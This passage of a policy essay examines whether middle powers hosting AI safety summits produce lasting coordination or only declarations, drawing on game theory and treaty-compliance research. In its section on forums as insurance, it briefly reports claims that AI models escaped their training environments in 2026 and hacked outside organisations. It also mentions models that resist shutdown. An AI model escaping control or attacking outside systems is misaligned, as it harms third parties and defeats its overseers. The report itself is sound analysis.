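# Middle powers as conveners of AI safety cooperation after 2025

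## Middle powers, convening, and the American change of course in 2025

Middle powers are states that rank below the great powers but can still influence international affairs. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers more narrowly to states or blocs that have no domestic company training the most capable AI models but matter as markets, rule-makers or diplomatic hosts. Since 2025, such states have hosted much of the international cooperation on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

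Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, are mostly American or Chinese. They make general-purpose AI, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the dangers that worry governments most: help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A model acquires these capabilities in training, and every product built on it has them, wherever people use it. Most governments therefore face risks from models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

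Governments began to cooperate on AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, with the United States closely involved. In 2025 a new American administration changed course. Observers disagree about what countries without frontier AI developers can now achieve as hosts. Some expect repeated meetings to lead to shared practice, while others expect only non-binding texts.

### Two meanings of "middle power"

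Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. Schwab and colleagues summarise the usual criteria as material and military capability, regional influence, conduct inside multilateral institutions, and the way a state describes itself in its diplomacy. These criteria can conflict, since a state may have a middling economy and army but little interest in mediation, or a large army and a habit of speaking for smaller countries. Canada and Australia are the standard examples because they meet nearly all the criteria.

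The use of "middle power" in AI policy is more recent. In 2025, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, applied the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the condition of wealth because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They instead consider whether a jurisdiction has a frontier developer. By their definition, it has none if, by 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53.

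Anyone with an estimate of training compute can apply this criterion, but the result depends on where the threshold is set and when it is applied. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models. Outside estimates put both companies below the Californian threshold, so Schwab and colleagues keep France and Canada in the group as boundary cases. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and using that figure might change how the two countries are classified. One much larger training run could also move France or Canada out of the group. Governments with a domestic model company also have a stake, which other governments lack, in how strictly rules treat developers.

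The United Kingdom is also hard to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Schwab and colleagues count the UK as a middle power, which makes more sense if the test is who controls the most consequential decisions about a model than if it is where the researchers work. The UK and France are doubtful middle powers on the older criteria too, since both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

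India fits the AI definition of a middle power because it has no frontier developer, but it fits the older one less well because it is the world's most populous country and a nuclear power. According to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, India's strategy is to use its digital public infrastructure and serve 22 languages, without trying to build every layer of the technology itself.

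Schwab and colleagues map the European Union alongside two of its members, France and Germany. The EU hosts no frontier developer as long as Mistral stays below that threshold. Its rules set it apart, because no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

In AI safety, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, rule-maker or diplomatic host. The definition is open to dispute and covers jurisdictions as different as Kenya and the EU, but they all have limited leverage. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost all the public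 bodies that evaluate AI in these jurisdictions lack the power to act on what they find.

### What a convener can and cannot do

Convening means bringing governments, companies or scientists together and steering them to a common result, without the power to compel them. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, follows the process from agenda to negotiation to implementation and finds that states have the decisive say at each stage, even when many companies, academics and campaigners take part. Among states, the host has several advantages.

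The host country chooses the guests. Britain held a closed meeting about risk in 2023, whereas India opened its 2026 summit to 300,000 people. In September 2026 France organised a UN Security Council session on malicious use of AI and the loss of control over advanced models. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the speakers included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited.

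The host also sets the agenda. Japan put AI before G7 ministers in 2016, when few governments had a policy on it, and Italy and Canada kept it on the agenda during their own presidencies. Japan's next presidency, in 2023, led to the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary set of eleven actions for developers of advanced AI.

The Netherlands prepared and negotiated the joint text of the first summit on military AI before delegates reached The Hague in 2023, and South Korea drafted the text for the second a year later. Drafters have to think about who might refuse to sign. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 after talks chaired by a South Korean. An official told Natorski that the chairman had steered the debate towards a framework that the United States would accept.

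Hosting a secretariat gives a state influence between meetings, though other members may come to resent it. Canada and France led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it grew from 14 states and the EU to 29 members. Natorski reports that the two countries' dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate strained the organisation. In 2024 its members tied it more closely to the OECD.

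A convener cannot make a government sign, order a developer to delay a model, or inspect a laboratory abroad. Even an agreed text may leave signatories wide discretion, as when the G7 governments wrote in the Hiroshima documents that jurisdictions could implement the actions in their own ways. Agreed wording still has some influence. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the G20 group of large economies cannot compel anybody, but national governments cite its language when they act at home.

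Convening can produce a declaration, which is a joint text that states aims or principles but obliges no one to do anything that others can check. It can also produce lasting coordination, which is joint practice that changes what governments or developers do and continues after the meeting that began it. A declaration can lead to lasting coordination. For instance, the United States set up its AI Safety Institute following the British summit of 2023.

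### The American change of course

Until 2025, American governments of both parties supported international texts on AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this record. Under Donald Trump's first administration, the United States endorsed the OECD principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Joe Biden, it endorsed the declaration of the 2023 summit, led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and backed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

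The United States changed course in February 2025 at France's AI Action Summit in Paris. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation and spoke of "hand-wringing about safety". More than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

Accounts of their reasons differ. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable". Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, writes that experts had called the text "devoid of any meaning" and that the countries that stayed out cited its emptiness, not opposition to AI safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little about national security, which fits Davies's account better. The UK also kept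 its own institute and went on working with other governments. Refusing to sign at Paris was therefore poor evidence on its own that a state had given up on cooperation.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) had the words "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its headline. The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Its remit was "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the announcement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center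 for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Much of this remit overlaps with what other governments call AI safety.

In October 2026 the centre was still working with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a newer abbreviation for the centre, covers a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as a tiny division that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

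The administration hardened its position on global institutions in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day, without American participation, the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum open to every country. According to CSIS, the administration took this position because it believes international rules slow innovation, suspects that China has growing influence over the bodies that write them, and doubts the large-scale risks that would justify them. It also prefers to set standards in practice, by getting other countries to adopt American chips, cloud services and models.

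The United States did not leave every forum. In August 2025 Kratsios travelled to Incheon, South Korea, for a ministerial meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, where he presented the administration's plans for AI exports (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and security, the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" but said it stood "ready to engage with countries to foster innovation". In July 2026 it was still on the membership list of the network of institutes, a body of ten government AI evaluators that has changed its name since its founding in 2024. The list appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the network's British member, the AI Security Institute.

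At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He then announced new export finance and an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a voluntary text. Brookings interprets this as a possible openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation. The Paris statement was also non-binding, however, so content probably mattered as well as legal form. The Indian text concentrated on spreading the use of AI and its economic benefits, which suited a government that wanted to sell the technology.

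Washington has also convened other governments. In June 2026 it hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, a grouping of free-market economies, and presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). As host of the G20 in 2026, it asked members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme", days before a planned meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, where AI was expected to come up.

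A middle power that convenes a meeting on AI can often expect an American delegation, and sometimes an American signature, but it will meet resistance if it proposes a new body with authority over the technology. At the main summit series, signatures have matched policy only loosely.

| Summit | Host | Type of outcome | US endorsed? | China endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Yes | Yes |
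| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Separate declarations by leaders and ministers; voluntary commitments by companies | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Voluntary declaration, mainly on adoption and development | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva, 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come | – | – |

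Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, where governments endorsed separate texts. The summits' themes changed with the hosts, from safety in Britain and South Korea to action in France and impact in India.

### Five tests of lasting coordination

Endorsements are easy to count, but they reveal little about what governments and companies do afterwards. Five questions get closer to it.

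1. Does the activity recur after the host moves on? The network of institutes began in November 2024 and was still meeting in July 2026, in Seoul. The Global Partnership on AI could not keep going on the strength of its founders and had to lean on the OECD.

2. Does it leave a product that others use? The OECD Recommendation of 2019 had 47 adherents by 2024, nine of them from outside the organisation, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in closely similar terms. By contrast, Latin American and Caribbean ministers who met in Montevideo in 2024 adopted a roadmap for strengthening their own dialogue, which gives an outsider little to work with.

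3. Does it change conduct? Canada convened the process that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, and states that joined destroyed millions of mines from their stockpiles. American endorsement of the Bletchley text in 2023 did not stop the next administration from disparaging its safety agenda fifteen months later.

4. Does someone check it? The Hiroshima code failed at first, because developers had no common way to report what they were doing about it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a questionnaire for that purpose, and researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology have since examined the published answers.

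5. Does it survive the absence of a great power? Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations for the UN's Global Dialogue, which opened on schedule with the United States absent. An appeal in September 2026 for binding safety measures on advanced AI had the support of more than 20 leaders, most of them European, but of neither the United States nor China, where the developers that such measures would have to reach are based.

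Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. The third deserves the most weight, because a forum can meet and publish a document every year without any developer changing how it trains or releases a model. The fifth is the hardest to apply. CSIS, for example, judges that Washington's rejection greatly reduces the near-term relevance of the Global Dialogue, so although the Dialogue has survived so far, it passes only narrowly. A great power can also remain a member on paper while being absent in practice. The American centre belongs to the network of institutes, but a member that has stopped publishing its research may contribute little to shared work on evaluation.

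## The case that convening builds lasting coordination

Defenders of convening argue that some problems in AI safety need a common choice more than force, and that a state outside the AI race is well placed to propose one. They do not usually believe that a host can compel developers, but they expect voluntary practice to become rules over time. They also think a standing forum costs little to maintain and is valuable in an emergency. Their arguments come from game theory, from research on international organisations, and from the ministers and campaigners who run the meetings.

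### Problems that need agreement more than force

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, how they would meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central station, and nearly all chose noon. They picked the booth because they expected the other person to pick it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

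Test methods, definitions of an incident and report formats pose a similar problem. Suppose countries A and B both want to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and each must choose between protocols X and Y. A prefers X and B prefers Y, but they can pool their results only if they choose the same one. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
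| A uses Y | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. The payoffs do not determine which one will occur. If the countries choose at random, the only stable way is for each to pick its favourite 60 percent of the time. They then match 48 percent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that a country gets by accepting the other's favourite.

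Suppose a host publicly proposes X, and B thinks A will follow with probability *r*. Following gives B an average of 2*r*, while holding out for Y gives it 3(1 − *r*), so B does better to follow once *r* is above 0.6. For A, whose favourite the host has proposed, the threshold is 0.4. The host therefore has to make B fairly confident that A will follow, and trust in the host helps. The host needs no penalties, because once both countries use X, B would drop from 2 to 0 by leaving. Schelling compared a mediator to a bystander who steps into a jammed crossing and starts directing traffic. Even the drivers who wait longest obey, because they still get through sooner than they would have otherwise.

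A proposal also works better early, because if B has already built its systems around Y and must spend *c* to convert, joining A on X is worth only 2 − *c*. Schwab and colleagues note that companies without clear guidance build separate compliance packages for each jurisdiction, which are costly to unify later. The rules already differ. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but below South Korea's compute threshold.

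Industries have solved coordination problems without a regulator. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* cites the American railways, which standardised time zones, track gauges and signalling through a voluntary body, the General Time Convention. The railways adopted the time zones in 1883, and Congress wrote them into law only in 1918.

Officials and companies have both supported international coordination on AI. The Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How said in a speech that governments with different regulations could still agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). At the New Delhi summit, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical infrastructure to develop (Digital Watch, 2026, *Policymaker’s Guide to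 International AI Safety Coordination*). Developers have a commercial reason to agree, since conflicting national rules break up their market. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the G7 countries to "resist the temptation to splinter" (Brookings, *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*).

At the same New Delhi session, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, raised the main objection, that standards stay on paper unless an agency can enforce them. The coordination game assumes that everyone wants to match, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that can gain by skipping a test has a reason to skip it even when its rivals follow the common method. There may also be little agreement to build on. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a lasting condition that companies should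 adapt to.

Defenders can accept much of this. An enforcing agency still needs a definition of what to enforce, and countries can link their rules without making them identical. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes how reports under the Hiroshima code can also connect to transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate, because the uncertainty made each player doubt that the others would pay. If governments and developers are in a similar position, shared definitions of danger could help with harder problems too, though they would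 not remove the temptation to cheat.

### A host that both rivals can accept

A proposal can become a focal point only if both the United States and China take it seriously, and neither is likely to defer to the other. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, made the case for Singapore as a convener in a 2025 interview with Wired. He argued that Singapore is one of the few countries on good terms with both East and West. He added that its leaders know it will not build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) and will have to live with what others build, so it has a strong interest in getting the likely builders to talk to each other.

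Tegmark's argument concerns motive as well as access. A host with its own frontier developer might use a safety meeting to slow that developer's competitors, but Singapore has no such developer. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Singapore's digital minister, Teo (2026), said that the country "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete on trust. She also worried that countries were coming to depend on systems they could neither control nor fully inspect. Singapore does have an interest in hosting, because it wants to attract AI researchers and companies, but that benefit depends on both sides continuing to visit.

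The argument assumes that the two rivals, the US and China, have something to discuss. Tegmark thinks they do, and Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* reports his 2024 prediction that both governments would introduce safety standards out of self-interest.

There is some evidence that researchers based in the United States and China will work together when a third country convenes them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists Tegmark and the American-based computer scientist Stuart Russell as authors alongside Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Singapore also ran an exercise in which experts tested AI models in regional languages and against regional values. *Strengthening global AI safety* lists China, India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian countries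 among the participants.

Strict neutrality may not be necessary. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the British summit of 2023, although Britain is a close American ally. This matters because few middle powers are as well placed between the United States and China as Singapore. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals with about $10 million to distribute, suggests that middle powers could be neutral parties in verifying agreements. The foundation's examples of middle powers include Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and it also wants democracies to have more influence over AI. China might reasonably doubt that such states are neutral, especially as inspectors.

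Events in 2026 gave sceptics two arguments. One is that the great powers can meet without a middle power as host. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes talks that September between senior US and Chinese officials at a bank's headquarters in New York. The two governments proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

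The space between the American and Chinese camps may also be shrinking. According to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), China gathered 29 countries in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, seven months after the United States launched Pax Silica. Washington reportedly told signatories of its AI statement that they could not belong to both sides, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes both countries as increasingly seeking AI partners in Southeast Asia. This competition gives Singapore influence, but it could also force Singapore to choose a side.

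Third-country hosts can still be useful when Washington and Beijing talk directly. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says that recent talks between the two had produced little except frustration, so a second channel has some value. An alert system for national security also leaves out most of the shared work on testing and definitions, which involves many other governments. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), a report on a London conference, describes middle powers as bridge-builders within existing forums. This role is more modest than brokering a deal between the great powers, and the evidence so far supports it better.

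### From voluntary practice to rules

Cyrus Hodes founded AI Safety Connect, which brings together officials, companies and researchers at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, he asks whether the growing number of summits and declarations is producing anything durable. Schwab and colleagues summarise the answer as being that coordination failures are structural, but "convergence through practice" is the most realistic way forward. In this account, voluntary commitments lead, without a prior treaty, to shared ways of assessing models, then to similar standards, and finally to market expectations that work much like regulation.

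Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a similar sequence, with aviation as the precedent. A company adopts an internal policy, and governments and other companies turn policies like it into broad joint commitments. Companies then work out how to meet the commitments, and what works becomes best practice. If too few companies follow it, a legislature can make it compulsory. Lawmakers can then copy a tested practice, which makes the law easier to write and harder for companies to dismiss as unworkable.

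The theory of orchestration explains what a host without power contributes to this process. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl developed it in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). An orchestrator works through intermediaries who join voluntarily and have access, skills or standing that it lacks. It can bring them together, suggest an agenda, offer money or expertise, and endorse their work. Unlike a regulator, it has no power to act directly on the companies it wants to influence or to punish them. The UN Environment Programme, for example, could not order companies to disclose their environmental effects, but it supported the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit body whose reporting template many companies adopted.

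The theory concerns international organisations, but it also fits middle-power governments. For the Hiroshima code, Japan was the orchestrator, the OECD the intermediary, and AI developers the targets. Orchestration works only if suitable intermediaries exist and share the orchestrator's aims. In AI safety, intermediaries' access can also depend on the companies they are supposed to influence. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain, Japan and Canada evaluate models themselves, but developers take part by agreement. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could withdraw.

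Supporters can point to several signs of hardening:

- In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely resembled the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found similar promises on testing for severe threats, on openness about what models can do, and on internal safety structures.
- Japan's procurement guideline of June 2026 sets out what evidence a supplier of generative AI must give a government buyer, wherever the model comes from. A company that wants the contract has to comply.
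- Singapore announced a programme in May 2026 to accredit independent AI testers. Teo explained that the government wants organisations that deploy AI to have it tested properly, but that they ask which testers they can trust.

Purchasing gives states without AI developers some leverage. *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, an announcement by the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, uses the phrase "demand-side governance" for the influence countries have through their markets, infrastructure, standards and investment. Mueller (2026) makes a related case for voluntary standards that companies, experts and other groups write together. Such standards build expectations into the design of a technology, and Mueller considers them the most promising "second-best" option when ideal regulation is out of reach.

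However, voluntary practice often stays voluntary. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force. Japan, which sponsored the Hiroshima code, had 25 relevant provisions, none of them binding. Market pressure may also work less well for AI than it did for data protection, where companies rebuilt their systems to meet EU rules and then had little reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for European customers. A counter-argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it would find separate versions expensive. How far European practice spreads therefore depends largely on whether a rule requires changes to the model or only to its documentation.

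Defenders mostly reply that voluntary cooperation takes time to harden into binding rules. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, report a discussion in New Delhi where participants compared AI with cybersecurity, in which decades of collaboration produced shared lists of software weaknesses and a habit of exchanging information. Schwab and colleagues add that eleven jurisdictions already have bodies to evaluate AI, and that giving their findings legal consequences would mainly require new mandates. That is encouraging, because governments could take this last step without a treaty. The cybersecurity comparison is less encouraging, because AI capabilities are changing much too fast for one new rule every few decades to keep up.

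### Forums as insurance

Even a forum that changes little in ordinary years might be useful in a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) concludes that lasting international governance may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. It recommends preparing treaty texts in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and giving AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

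Some invented figures illustrate the insurance argument. Suppose that a forum costs $10 million a year and that the chance of a serious AI crisis is 1 percent a year. The forum pays for itself if it would reduce the damage from a crisis by more than $1 billion. A major cyberattack or an engineered disease could cause far more damage than that.

Mengesha describes how other fields prepare for emergencies. Nuclear agencies share a scale for classifying incidents, so officials do not have to argue over terms during an accident. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In the United States, designated agencies coordinate the operators of critical infrastructure. AI has few equivalents because everyone would share the benefits, while the companies that slow down or keep staff in reserve would bear most of the costs. A neutral host that pays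 for a secretariat would take on a small part of those costs.

The Grok scandal illustrates what can happen without preparation. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualised images an hour, including some of minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, French authorities raided offices, and the European Commission ordered the company to preserve documents. xAI then blocked such images where they were illegal. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls this an easy case, because governments broadly agreed that the images were wrong, and proposes that national institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders.

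The Grok case also weakens the insurance argument. The network of institutes had existed for more than a year when the scandal began, yet governments acted separately. Knowing their counterparts abroad was evidently not enough to make them coordinate. In a worse crisis, leaders might ignore such a forum and deal directly with the developer or with Washington. A forum could even do harm if governments assumed that having one made them ready and prepared less at home.

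Mengesha argues that a forum should settle procedures before it needs them. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do if certain events occurred and what resources they would commit. Officials could compare the plans, find gaps and run drills. To discourage empty promises, participants might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha judges these arrangements against an uncoordinated response, so they can be worth having even if they guarantee nothing. This argument supports a forum with tested procedures much more strongly than one that only holds meetings.

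The incidents of summer 2026 made preparation look more urgent. The German Marshall Fund reports that OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic later found its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Some people at the AI companies also want plans in place. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly harmful but signed the appeal because he thinks planning is better than panic.

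### What supporters expect to see

If the focal-point argument is right, governments would adopt common definitions and report formats before anyone requires them to, and keep using them after the host has moved on. Two laws that require incident reports but define incidents differently would be evidence of stricter regulation, but not much evidence of coordination. A neutral host would also keep attracting American and Chinese participants when relations between their governments are poor. If attendance rises and falls with each summit between the two presidents, the host is adding little.

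If countries are converging through practice, their tenders, accreditation rules and statutes should use wording from voluntary texts. Schwab and colleagues propose repeating their survey after twelve months, when bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria may have progressed. Supporters would expect the binding share of provisions to rise above 22 percent and more of the new duties to apply to developers. One year is a short time for legislation, but the claim would be very hard to disprove if supporters asked for decades.

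The next serious cross-border incident will test the insurance argument. Supporters would expect institutes to exchange technical information within a day or two, using established contacts and practised procedures, and governments to act on it together. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 as a chance to lead on safeguards against losing control of AI, but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

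## The case that convening produces only declarations

Critics of convening fall into two groups. Structural sceptics argue that, on the central problems of AI safety, whoever abandons a shared restraint gains an advantage, so a host cannot get signatories to hold back. The other group thinks middle powers have some influence but should direct it elsewhere, either to coping with AI that others build or to assets that the United States and China need.

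### Restraint as a prisoner's dilemma

Slowing down differs from a coordination game, such as choosing a test method, because each developer does best when its rival slows down and it does not. If developers A and B each have a new model, for example, each does best by releasing its own at once while the other waits until it can show that its model is safe.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
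| A waits | Both get 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | Both get 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and get 1, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a host persuades both developers to sign a promise to wait. The signatures leave every number in the table unchanged, so A still gains 1 by breaking its promise, even if it is certain that B will wait. The promise would matter only if breaking it carried a penalty. If a developer that breaks its promise has a probability *p* of being caught and then loses *d* in fines or contracts, it will wait only if *pd* is greater than 1. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10, far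 more than anything at stake in the table. When nobody can check whether developers are following a declaration, *p* is close to zero.

Developers have reasons to withhold data on dangerous capabilities. A developer that reveals how its model helps with hacking may lose customers and attract regulators, while a rival that stays silent learns from the warning without taking those risks. Chatham House notes that developers also have security reasons to keep quiet about weaknesses in their systems.

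Cooperation can hold if A and B face the same choice many times, because each can threaten that, after the other's first breach, it will release every model without waiting. Let *δ* be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. Always waiting is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while cheating brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, so waiting is better if *δ* is at least 1/3. If a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the condition becomes *δ<sup>k</sup>* ≥ 1/3. A developer with a *δ* of 0.9 will keep its word if others would discover a breach within ten rounds, but one with a *δ* of 0.6 will do so only if they would discover it within two.

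Structural sceptics doubt that the leading developers care enough about later rounds to cooperate now. Many people in the industry and in government expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain an advantage that no rival could match. A developer that expects to win outright has little reason to fear retaliation.

The payoffs change, however, if developers come to believe that a hasty release could badly hurt them too. If releasing against a rival that waits is then worth 2 instead of 4, A does better to wait as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to wait, and meetings that build confidence become useful. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous developers believe their own models are.

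### Promises that change little

Governments generally keep the agreements they sign, even when nobody enforces them. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars concluded that punishment matters little. In their view, states that fall short usually do so because of vague wording, a lack of capacity or unforeseen change, and they need help more than sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears few mistakes in either and decides rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less practice may just have chosen easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and rarely spend years negotiating one they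 expect to break.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

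Several well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers, and the second let land-based missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. In world trade, where cooperation did deepen, governments also strengthened enforcement by making retaliation against violators almost automatic.

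The treaties on nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are exceptions, since they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway. That is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test, because some political change contributes to almost any deep agreement.

By this argument, high compliance with a voluntary text on AI is weak evidence of success. A company that already tests its models for help with biological weapons gives up nothing by promising to continue. A fairer measure is how far the company's practice departs from what it did before the meeting, or from where it was already heading. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument fails if coordination problems are more common than game theorists assume, and that even a shallow agreement can be worth having.

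### Why Chatham House expects progress only after a crisis

The Chatham House study of March 2026, by Rowan Wilkinson and three colleagues, describes the politics that keep AI agreements shallow. It names four barriers:

- Rivalry between the United States and China. Washington sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and Beijing cannot accept inspectors with access to model weights and training processes.
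- Weak institutions. International bodies lack enforcement powers, and the UN's search for consensus tends towards the lowest common denominator.
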